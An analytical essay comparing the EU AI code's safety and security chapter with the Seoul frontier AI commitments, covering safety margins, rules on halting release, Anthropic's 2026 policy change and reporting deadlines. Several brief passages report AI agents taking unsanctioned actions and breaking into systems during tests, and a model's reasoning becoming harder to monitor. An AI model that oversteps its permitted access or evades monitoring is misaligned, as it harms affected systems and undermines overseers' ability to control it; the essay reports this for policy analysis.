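The chapter's other major addition is the safety margin, an allowance in case the company has underestimated the risk. The following example is invented.

A company tests how well a model can break into computer networks. It believes a model that completes 40% of the test tasks could give real help to attackers, so it sets a risk tier at 40% and decides that a model at this tier needs extra safeguards, such as limiting the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers. Its new model completes 30% of the tasks, and the extra safeguards aren't ready.

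If 40% is also the company's Seoul threshold, the model has not crossed it. The company must monitor the ten-point gap, but it can release the model without the extra safeguards.

Under the chapter, the company has to apply its margin. If the margin is 15 points, adding it to the score gives 45%, which is above the 40% tier. The company must then treat the model as if it had reached the tier, and without the extra safeguards the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria. It can't go ahead until it has dealt with the problem. In effect, the margin lowers the limit from 40% to 25%.

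The size of the margin decides the outcome:

| Margin | Score plus margin | Has the model reached the 40% tier? | Release without the extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Seoul) | 30% | No | Yes |
| 5 points | 35% | No | Yes |
| 10 points | 40% | Yes, exactly | No |
| 15 points | 45% | Yes | No |

The company chooses the margin, but the margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. People may also find ways around the safeguards.

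Statistics can help set the margin. Suppose the test's 100 tasks are a fair sample of those an attacker would face. The standard error of a 30% score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. The company might allow nine points for this uncertainty and six more because customers will give the model better tools than its testers did, for a total margin of 15 points. With only 50 tasks, the interval would run from about 17% to 43%, so chance alone could make a model that belongs above the tier appear to fall within it. A five-point margin would be hard to defend with either test.

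Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare either its average result or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger sample. They also suggest setting limits well below the level of real danger. If anyone will be able to download a model's weights, the developer might set the limit halfway to a human expert's ability, because it can't take the model back after release.

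Some companies used a margin for error before the chapter existed. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyber-attacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Such an alert gives a company time to prepare before a model reaches the level the company considers dangerous. The chapter requires every signatory to include a margin for error for every systemic risk.

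A margin doesn't guarantee caution, however. The company in the example could move its tier from 40% to 55%, keep the 15-point margin, and have an effective limit of 40% again. The chapter adds a requirement to justify the tier and the margin separately, so the company would have to explain why a model that completes half of the tasks is not yet dangerous.

### Overall risk and forecasts

A company that signed the Seoul commitments can check each threshold in turn and stop once it finds the model is below them all. A signatory of the EU code must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. This extra step makes sense because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. If a company accepted a 1% chance of each of four independent disasters, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

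In practice, the risks also interact. A model that can act on its own for a long time is more dangerous if it is also good at breaking into computers, and separate tests of the two abilities could miss this. The chapter doesn't explain how to combine the risks, so a company could declare the total acceptable in a short paragraph. But it would have to justify that judgment, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

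The chapter also introduces forecasts, whereas under the Seoul text companies monitor how close a model is to a threshold. For each risk that has tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies. It must also state its assumptions and uncertainties.

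METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced models, published a safety framework template based mainly on the EU code's safety and security chapter. The template has a separate section for estimates of when a company's models will reach new levels of capability. Any company can copy the template, but it still has to work out the dates. Knowing these dates would help the AI Office prepare, for instance by finding specialists before a company's models reach a new level of biological capability.

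A company breaks no rule if its forecast turns out wrong. But if it predicted that a step would take two years and it took four months, the company would have shown that it doesn't understand its own progress very well, which would be a good reason to ask it for wider safety margins.

### What the chapter left out

The EU chapter does not keep the Seoul commitments' expectation that governments help to set the thresholds. It requires a company's Framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed with a model, so a company can comply by writing that outside actors have no influence.

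The chapter's description covers what a company does with a particular model after setting its limits, while paragraph II of the Seoul commitments is about where the company sets them. The description is closer to paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". No measure in the chapter requires a company to consult anyone when it defines its tiers.

The drafters probably had a good reason for this, since it would have been strange for an EU code to have American companies ask the US government how much risk Europeans should accept. The AI Office can question a company's criteria after the company has written them, which gives the EU influence it lacked under the Seoul text. Still, a regulator that reviews a limit has less influence than a government that helps write it, because the regulator starts from the company's proposal.

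The Seoul duty to align thresholds with international agreements has no counterpart in the code either. The drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four named risks, as the AI Act required. The opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives standards and metrics from AI safety institutes as examples of such approaches. The drafters therefore did some of the alignment themselves, but companies don't have to check their own tiers against anything international. They may rely on international standards where these cover the same matters.

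According to Pistillo, the code's second draft, of December 2024, asked companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and to align them with international approaches. The final text contains neither request. The common scale may be the most important thing the drafters removed, since it would have let outsiders see at once which company tolerated more risk.

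The chapter also has no direct equivalent of Seoul's examples of intolerable situations. Its risk scenarios come close, but they describe how harm might happen rather than which cases the company would refuse to tolerate. Someone without technical training can understand "a student with no laboratory experience could make a nerve agent with the model's help" much more easily than "Tier 3 on our chemistry evaluation". The second draft had suggested harmful scenarios as one way to describe the tiers, which would have preserved some of this clarity.

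The EU code keeps the Seoul commitments' duty to explain the choice of thresholds and strengthens it. Signatories must justify their criteria as well as describe them, and the AI Office can read the justification.

### What happened to the governments' own thresholds?

In the Seoul ministerial statement of 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, and they aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement, so Zhipu.ai's home government had made no such promise.

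The governments don't seem to have delivered shared thresholds, either at the Paris summit in February 2025 or since. A month before the summit, The Future Society and its partners were still calling on participants to supply concrete thresholds. Raman and colleagues, writing in February, had no common definition or scale of intolerable risk to work from. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had set up a working group and asked the public for ideas.

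The chapter's omissions therefore matter less than they seem to. The Seoul companies could not align their thresholds with an international agreement on AI risk because none existed. They could refer to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, which the ministers had mentioned, but those treaties don't specify how much information about nerve agents a chatbot may have. The clause would have become useful only if governments had done what they agreed to do.

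### Can a company just write lenient criteria?

Some researchers share the sceptics' objection that companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. In a 2024 survey of AI experts by Risto Uuk and colleagues, cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

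The lack of a common scale makes the problem worse. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set their risk tiers differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, even if both followed the chapter's procedure correctly. The company with stricter criteria would lose time and customers to the other, so competition gives both a reason to be lenient.

Under the chapter, a company must explain how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The chapter doesn't define "acceptable", but the better reading is that the word has a meaning independent of the company's criteria, and that the AI Office can tell a company that its criteria permit too much risk. If "acceptable" just meant "within the company's criteria", the justification would be circular and every set of criteria would pass. The chapter supports the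 better reading by requiring appropriate tiers and by telling readers to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

The AI Office also receives the full Framework of every signatory with a relevant model, which no outsider did under the Seoul commitments. This lets it compare the companies' tiers even without a common scale. If eight companies require extra safeguards at roughly the same level of biological capability and a ninth requires them only at a much higher level, the ninth will have to explain why. For each model, the company must also tell the AI Office how large its margins are and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold.

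Whether this works depends on who reads the documents. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in total to implement the Act. They praised the existing staff but said it was nobody's job there to follow frontier AI developments and think about what they meant for the office's work. A reviewer who didn't know about those developments could check that a Framework contains a margin but would struggle to tell whether 15 points is enough.

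Raman and colleagues propose instead that governments decide how much harm a society will accept, and that developers prove their models stay below that level. They argue that companies can't set the level alone, because tolerance for risk differs between countries and institutions, and damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. The chapter covers much of the developers' role through tests, estimates, margins and written justifications, but neither document has governments decide how much harm is acceptable.

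The objection is partly right, because companies still make the first and most important choice, and a determined company could write criteria that are lenient but well argued. But it would have to defend them to a regulator that has read its competitors' criteria, which the Seoul commitments did not require. The AI Office could reduce this leeway without changing the code, since signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter together with its guidance on the AI Act. Guidance on roughly where a biological or cyber tier should lie would restore much of the comparable scale dropped after the second draft.

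## Did the code drop the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all?

The EU code omits the phrase "not to develop or deploy a model at all", but it still has a rule against going ahead with a dangerous model. That rule is mostly stricter than the Seoul promise for a model that a company plans to sell in the EU. It has less force while a model is still in training, and it probably doesn't cover a model that never reaches the EU market.

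The Seoul promise is in paragraph IV of the text on the UK government's website. Under it, companies will set out the processes they intend to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed their thresholds. These include developing and deploying the model further only if the company assesses that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

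Only the "at all" sentence is a direct promise about what a company will do with a model. In the rest of the paragraph, companies promise to have a procedure, and in paragraph VI they promise to follow it. The direct promise applies only if mitigations "cannot" be applied. A company whose filter needs another four months of work could argue that it isn't in the extreme case, because it will be able to apply the filter later. Only its own procedure would then prevent it from developing or deploying the model.

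The chapter's rule is Measure 4.2. In the European Commission's final text, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. In particular, it must:

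1. keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. put safety or security mitigations in place;
3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

### Where the EU rule is stricter

The code differs most from the Seoul commitments when a company doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Paragraph IV of the commitments applies once a model's risks have reached a threshold. If a company's tests are unfinished or contradictory, it hasn't found that the model reached one, so it can proceed. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, the company must find that the risks are acceptable, so missing evidence counts against release. A company could still make that finding on weak evidence, though the AI Office could object.

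Measure 4.2 also applies when a company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Suppose a company's model is safe enough today, but the company plans to connect it to tools next month that will make it much better at breaking into networks. The company has to act now under the code, while under the Seoul commitments it would only have to keep monitoring how close the model is to its threshold. The chapter doesn't define "soon", so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether a danger six months away counts.

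The Seoul commitments do not define "deploy", and a company could read it to mean release to customers. Measure 4.2 lists the use of a model separately from making it available on the market, so the measure can cover a company that runs its own model to write code or to help train the next model. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone else gets access to it.

The chapter also covers models already on the market. Paragraph IV could cover these, since a company that keeps offering a model is arguably still deploying it, but it doesn't mention taking a model back. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawal, where the company stops supplying the model, and recall, where it tries to get back or disable the copies people already have. It also lists milder steps, such as changing the licence or restricting what customers may do. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall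 a model, but Measure 4.2 requires the company to act without waiting for an order.

A company can withdraw or recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching off access. If anyone can download the weights, recall is close to impossible because the company doesn't control the copies. Only the decision before release really counts for such a model, so the company needs to take more care with it.

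### Does anything in the chapter stop a training run?

The code arguably dropped the half of the pledge about development. The Seoul companies promised not to develop a model in the extreme case, but none of the three steps in Measure 4.2 is to stop training. The first concerns the model's availability on the market, the second adds safeguards, and the third requires more assessment. The first also includes the words "as necessary", which seem to let the company decide whether it needs to do anything.

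The argument leaves out the sentence before the list, which allows development, like the other activities it covers, only if the risks are acceptable. The list begins with "in particular", so it doesn't exclude other measures, and pausing training could be an appropriate one. "As necessary" most naturally means that the company takes whichever market step the situation requires. It can hardly mean that the company may do nothing, because the company still can't proceed until the risks are acceptable.

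The weakness is in the timing. The full assessment, which ends in a decision on whether the risks are acceptable, need not come until shortly before release, and by then most of the training is over. A halt during training would have to come about like this:

1. The company picks trigger points, for example each time it has used a certain amount of computing power, and justifies them in its Framework.
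2. A lighter evaluation at one of these points gives a worrying result.
3. The company assesses the model more broadly or deeply, or runs the full process.
4. The full process ends with a finding that the risks are not acceptable.
5. The company may not continue development until it has dealt with them.

The rule can fail at the third step, because the company can choose deeper testing over the full process. If it does, it never formally decides that the risks are unacceptable, so nothing clearly obliges it to stop.

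A workable reading of Measure 4.2 is that a company must stop and decide once its evaluations give it good reason to doubt that the risks are acceptable. The chapter's instruction to read every measure in light of its aim supports this reading. A stricter reading, under which a company may not develop a model until it has found the risks acceptable, would forbid every training run, since nobody can evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet.

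If a company had to stop all training as soon as it found a problem, it also couldn't use fine-tuning, one of the most common ways to fix it. The chapter gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation. The Seoul promise avoids this difficulty because it applies only when no mitigation would work. The need to allow such fixes may be why the drafters didn't include an order to halt training among the listed steps, although they gave no such reason.

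### Models that never reach the EU market

The Seoul promise covers every frontier model a company builds, no matter where it sells the model or whether it sells it at all. The EU rule depends on the AI Act, whose duties don't apply to a model the company keeps out of the EU.

If a company intends to sell the model in the EU, the chapter applies well before release. The chapter's opening principles cover development before a model reaches the market, and the company's Framework must take account of the models it is developing and using as well as those it sells. The company must have the Framework in place within four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release.

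But a company could also decide that a model's risks are unacceptable, keep it out of Europe and release it everywhere else. That would break its Seoul promise if the risks were also above its thresholds, but the AI Office could do little about it.

The hardest case is a model that stays inside the company. Such a model probably falls outside Measure 4.2, because the full assessment is compulsory only before a model goes on the market or when a later change undermines the company's original reasons for calling its risks acceptable. Neither happens to a model that nobody outside the company can buy. The Act's exclusion of research models also supports this reading. Measure 4.2 does cover "use", which suggests that the drafters had internal models in mind, but the word probably matters mainly for models that the company also sells or is about to sell.

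This leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company builds a very capable model for its own research and sells a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers. The company must assess the smaller model before releasing it in the EU, but it may never have to decide whether the risks of the larger, more dangerous model are acceptable. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, as the 2026 break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. The Seoul promise covers the larger model, but nobody can enforce that promise.

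### How the drafters changed the rule

The rule on not proceeding changed substantially in the seven months before the final text. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and the other chairs and vice-chairs published in December 2024, had a separate commitment on development and deployment decisions. That commitment included a measure titled "Conditions for not proceeding". In the third draft, the chairs merged the commitment with the one on deciding whether risks are acceptable.

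| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the risk assessment affects the decision | The company sets up a process to decide whether and how to proceed | The comparison with the company's criteria informs the decision | The company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Must the Framework list conditions for not proceeding? | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Must the Framework include a plan for stopping? | Yes, for taking a model out of use and falling back on another | Yes, also for ceasing development | Not expressly |
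| Pausing during training | Not mentioned; more evidence needed before the next milestone if a high tier is near | Procedures to spot changes in risk that "warrant pausing development" | Not mentioned |
| Releasing a model in stages | The Framework describes whether and how | Best efforts, as necessary | One example of a safety mitigation |

The code's central rule became much firmer between the second draft and the final text. In the second draft, a company mainly promised to write down when it would stop, which resembles the procedural part of Seoul's paragraph IV. In the third, the risk assessment only had to "inform" the decision to proceed, so a company could have noted an unacceptable risk and given other reasons for going ahead, although a separate measure required it to reduce the risk first. In the final text, the decision to proceed depends on the result of the assessment.

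However, the final code dropped much of the planning that went with the rule. Under the third draft, a company had to describe in advance the steps it would take to stop developing, offering or using a model. Under the final code, its Framework needs only a high-level description of its processes and of the mitigations each risk tier would require. On this point the chapter is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised "explicit processes". A company that has never planned a halt will find it harder to carry one out, especially if customers already depend on the model.

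The third draft also asked companies to admit, where appropriate, that they had no mitigations yet for a given tier. Its example was a model that could fully automate cyber-attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. A company would need very strong protection against theft before its model reached that tier. The drafters noted that such protection did not yet exist, so the company would have had to keep its models below the tier until it did. This is close to Seoul's extreme case, in which no mitigation works and the company must not build the model. The final chapter has no such example, and it doesn't require a company to state in its Framework that it lacks safeguards for the next tier.

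The drafters explained some of their changes, but not the most important cuts. With the second draft, they said they had added detail about the decision process in response to feedback. With the third, they said they had merged the two commitments to streamline the process and renamed one to avoid confusion with model evaluations. They also dropped a fixed six-monthly reassessment because it might create unnecessary work. The final text has no such notes, so there is no recorded reason for removing the pause in training and the plan for stopping. These cuts may simply have resulted from the reduction from sixteen safety commitments to ten.

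Both drafts cited the Seoul commitments by name, but only paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders. The drafters clearly knew the Seoul text, yet they did not present their rule on not proceeding as a version of paragraph IV. This makes it hard to argue that they meant either to keep the pledge or to drop it.

### Seoul's way out

A company that no longer wants to keep its promise under paragraph IV can change it without asking permission or giving notice beforehand. The opening part of the Seoul text on the UK government's website allows companies' approaches to evolve, as long as they announce each change and give their reasons.

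How much this allows depends on what an "approach" is. The wording favours a broad reading, under which the promises themselves can change, because the text refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and one of those paragraphs contains the promise not to develop or deploy. On a narrow reading, a company may change only how it keeps its promises, for example by replacing one kind of threshold with another. Either way, it must still meet the three outcomes, the first of which is that it effectively identifies, assesses and manages risks.

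The clause also gives the evolving science as the reason for allowing changes. A company would have a good reason to replace a threshold if researchers found that it measured the wrong thing. Dropping a promise because it had become expensive would fall outside the clause's stated reason, although nothing in the text forbids it.

The EU code has no similar clause. A signatory can update its Framework, as long as it records what it changed and why, but it can't use an update to release itself from Measure 4.2. It could, however, loosen its criteria for acceptable risk and still comply with Measure 4.2. Unlike the Seoul companies, it would have to justify the new criteria to the AI Office.

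### A test case: Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic signed both documents and had the best-known promise to pause of any AI company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This went further than paragraph IV, because Anthropic would have had to pause even if the safeguards were merely late.

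Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the promise. It separates what Anthropic thinks the industry should do from what the company will do by itself. It first gives safety recommendations for the whole industry, then describes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the company's goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which outsiders may review. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

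Anthropic's reasons concerned competition and flexibility. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. The news site Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

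The company's argument has some merit. If one careful laboratory stops and the others don't, less careful companies will still build the most dangerous models. But a promise to stop matters most when a company is most tempted to continue, and the new policy removes the promise in that situation. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by laboratories worthless.

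It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul promise. Paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do. A company that continues because a rival is ahead has not assessed that the risks would stay below its thresholds, so a policy that allows this doesn't fit the paragraph. But Anthropic would break the promise not to develop or deploy only if it went beyond changing its policy and went ahead with a model it couldn't make safe.

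Anthropic can also rely on Seoul's clause on changing approaches. It published the new policy and its representatives gave reasons, which is most of what the clause requires. However, the executive cited competition rather than new science. On the broad reading of the clause, Anthropic probably stayed within the Seoul commitments, but only because they allow a company to give up a central promise by announcing the change.

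Companies can revise such policies quickly. Anthropic published three revisions between September 2023 and the release of version 3.0. By 8 July 2026, less than five months after that release, it had reached version 3.4, which kept the appendix on competitors. Some changes added oversight. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.2 lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, request an outside review of a Risk Report, and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers. Even if a review finds that a model is too dangerous, the review doesn't oblige the company to stop.

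Measure 4.2 is harder to avoid because it has no exception for competition. Commitment 6 does have a similar exception, under which a company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. The lack of such an exception in Measure 4.2 suggests that a signatory can't release an unacceptably risky model just because a rival has released a riskier one.

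But the new policy does not by itself breach the code. The chapter doesn't require a company's public policy to be the same document as the Framework it gives the AI Office, so a company could have a flexible policy worldwide and a stricter one for Europe. If it wrote the exception for competitors into its Framework, the AI Office would have good grounds to reject it, because the company must justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable.

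A signatory could still bring competition into the criteria by comparing its model with those its rivals already sell. But the chapter is concerned with the risks "stemming from the model", and a model that helps someone build a weapon is still harmful even if another would have helped too. The argument from rivals' models isn't absurd, because withholding one model might protect nobody. If the AI Office accepted it, though, every company could cite the others' models, and Measure 4.2 would stop very few releases.

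According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. The AI Act now provides some of the regulation they said was missing, since it also applies to their competitors, but only in the EU. If Anthropic built a model that it couldn't make safe while a rival was ahead, Measure 4.2 would keep the model off the European market. Anthropic could still sell it in the United States without breaking the code, but doing so would break the Seoul commitments.

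## What must a company tell the regulator before and after release?

A company that signed the EU code must give the AI Office the Framework, which covers the whole company, and a Model Report on each model it releases in the EU. It must keep both up to date, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a release. The Seoul companies promised governments much less. They would share sensitive details "as appropriate", and each company decides what is appropriate.

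### What the Seoul companies promised to share

Paragraph VII of the Seoul text deals mainly with what companies tell the public. Companies can't publish some details, for example because they would help an attacker. According to the UK government's text, companies "should still share" these with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint.

The Seoul commitments' sentence on sharing information with "trusted actors" sets no deadline or format and lists no topics. It doesn't define "trusted actors", so a company could send its test results to an industry association and nothing to any government. It also uses "should", although the promise of public transparency in the same paragraph uses "will". The list of best practices adds only that companies will "work toward information sharing", without naming a recipient. A company could claim to have done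 all of this by meeting officials once a year and describing its latest model in general terms.

An informal promise has the advantage of covering models that are still in training or that the company never sells, because it doesn't depend on a release. Officials and engineers may also be more open in a meeting than in a document that lawyers have checked.

### The Framework

The EU rules are much more detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires the Framework to cover trigger points for testing, risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts, and to explain how the company will update it and who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study, confirms that explaining who is responsible for what is compulsory.

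The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it. A document is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own rules require, so the company controls when the five days begin.

In its yearly review, the company must check whether its processes suit the way it expects to develop and sell models over the next twelve months, and whether it has followed them. If it expects to depart from the Framework, it needs a plan to put that right. The chapter expressly requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and any update, but not this review. If a company skipped a required test and recorded this in its review, the AI Office might not find out unless it asked.

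The deadlines may let a company adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release, although CSET argued that companies can't do this because they have to define their criteria in advance. The Framework must be ready two weeks before release, but this rule seems to apply only to the first version. A company that found in late February 2027 that its new model exceeded a risk tier could raise the tier, confirm the new Framework on Friday 26 February, release the model on Monday 1 March and show the AI Office the new text on 5 March. It would have to record what it changed and why, but the AI Office could object to the reason only after the release.

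The AI Office has begun to explain what it will accept in a Framework. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that the taskforce of code signatories discussed "marginal-risk clauses" at a meeting on 17 July 2026. Such a clause lets a company release a riskier model if its competitors already sell comparably unsafe ones. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office accepts these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A company therefore cannot justify a release merely by citing a rival's model. This position is still more lenient than the wording of Measure 4.2, which contains no exception for competition. The AI Office has not settled how a company would prove that a rival's model is less safe.

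### The Model Report

The Model Report shows how the company applied its Framework to one model. It begins with the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it.

In the same part, the company must set out the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. It must also provide the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. This information helps the AI Office tell whether a model that gives detailed advice on breaking into a network, for example, is behaving as the company intended.

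Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify proceeding by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, and it must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might consider the risk of cyber-attacks acceptable partly because its model loses track of a task after about four hours. It would then name as a condition that new software lets the model work for days. If that happened, the company could hardly claim that its old assessment was still valid, because it had named the condition itself.

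In the longest part of its submission, the company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, describe the tasks and the scoring, and explain how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. Where possible, it compares the scores with human scores. It must also compare the risks when its safeguards are working with the risks when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

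The scoring can decide the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do. It assumed that a model that refuses a dangerous task could have completed it. Imagine a test of 100 tasks in which a model completes 30, refuses 20 and fails 50. The score depends on what the company does with the refusals:

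- as successes: 50/100, or 50%;
- as failures: 30/100, or 30%;
- left out: 30/80, or 37.5%.

If the company's risk tier begins at 40%, only the first method, which is OpenAI's, puts the model in that tier. OpenAI's method is therefore more cautious, but another company could choose a different one.

Martino Lena objects that nothing distinguishes such a judgement from a technical detail, and that the code lets companies decide how much to justify. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which companies make these judgements, so that it can compare them. The chapter already does part of this by requiring companies to describe their scoring and keep a record of key decisions. But companies decide which decisions are key, and a reader could easily miss one scoring rule in a long report.

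The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what a test was like, but too few to find rare behaviour. In cyber tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, models took actions that nobody had sanctioned in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. If somebody drew five of those runs at random, the chance of missing all ten would be

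(112/122) × (111/121) × (110/120) × (109/119) × (108/118) ≈ 0.65.

The sample would therefore include one of the ten only about 35% of the time. A 95% chance would require sampling 31 runs. The chapter partly compensates by requiring companies to add any individual run that matters for understanding a risk and by letting the AI Office ask for more random samples.

For each safeguard, the company must explain how well it resists attempts to get round it and what its limits are. The chapter's example of a limit is that training a model on cases of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The report also covers protection against theft and includes any reports from outside evaluators.

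The company must then describe its plans for the next six months: how it intends to develop the model further (including with the help of other AI models), how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. Signatories and the AI Office understand that these plans may change, so a company can drop one without breaking the code.

Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that affect risk more widely. Examples are a new way to make models more capable, a technique that makes it easier to train a model across many sites, and a change that makes a model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) harder for humans to read. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the monitoring was less reliable. A change of this kind belongs in the Model Report, but the Seoul text doesn't mention anything similar.

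Small companies may give less detail, and one report can cover several models if a reader couldn't understand them separately.

### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. It notified the Commission on 18 January that the model qualifies. The dates below are the latest the chapter allows.

| Date | Duty |
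|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirm the Framework, two weeks before release and four weeks after notifying the Commission |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office the Framework, five business days after confirming it |
| 1 March 2027 | Finish the full risk assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the full Model Report, if the company delayed it by 15 business days |
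| 1 September 2027 | Renew the Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable |
| 1 March 2028 | Carry out the first yearly review of the Framework |
| 1 March 2037 | Keep technical documentation until at least this date |

The company has to meet both deadlines for the Framework. If it had notified the Commission on 4 January, it would have had to confirm the Framework by 1 February.

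A company can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, which the chapter doesn't define. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the test results, the samples and the description of safeguards. During the delay, the AI Office may therefore have the company's conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

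The company can skip the September renewal if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified. The chapter doesn't specify when the six months start, so a company that delivered its full report on 22 March could argue that the renewal was due on 22 September.

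A company must also update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Such grounds can include an incident or near miss involving a similar model, even a competitor's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies with comparable models may have had reason to reconsider their own reports. The update should follow within "a reasonable amount of time", but the code doesn't set a number of days.

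The rule is stricter for deliberate changes. Suppose the company plans to let the model use customers' email accounts from Monday 14 June, and this undermines its earlier assessment. It must finish a new full assessment and update the report before that day. But if it confirms the update on Friday 11 June, it has until 18 June to send the update to the AI Office, when customers may already have been using the new version for four days. The company can also ask for the 15-day delay on an update.

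Some information stays with the company unless the AI Office asks for it. This includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into products, the evaluations and the safeguards. If the company relies on a particular method to comply with the code, it must also be able to show why it chose that method. It doesn't have to keep these records in one place, but it must be able to compile them on request.

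### A notification, not an application

Under the EU code's safety and security chapter, a company doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model, whereas a drug company needs authorisation to sell a new medicine in the EU. The final text requires only that the AI Office have the Model Report "by the time" the model goes on the market, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says a company must submit it before release. A company can send hundreds of pages in the morning and release the model in the afternoon. The AI Office doesn't have to reply, and its silence doesn't mean it agrees.

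There are good reasons to require notification rather than approval. Approval would need a large expert staff, and a queue at the AI Office would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Approval might also weaken the company's responsibility, because after an accident the company could point out that the regulator had approved the model, whereas under notification the company alone decides that the risks are acceptable.

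The arrangement works worst for models with downloadable weights. If a company published such a model on 1 March and delivered the full report on 22 March, thousands of people might download it before anyone at the AI Office saw the test results, and nobody could recall those copies.

### Internal use before release

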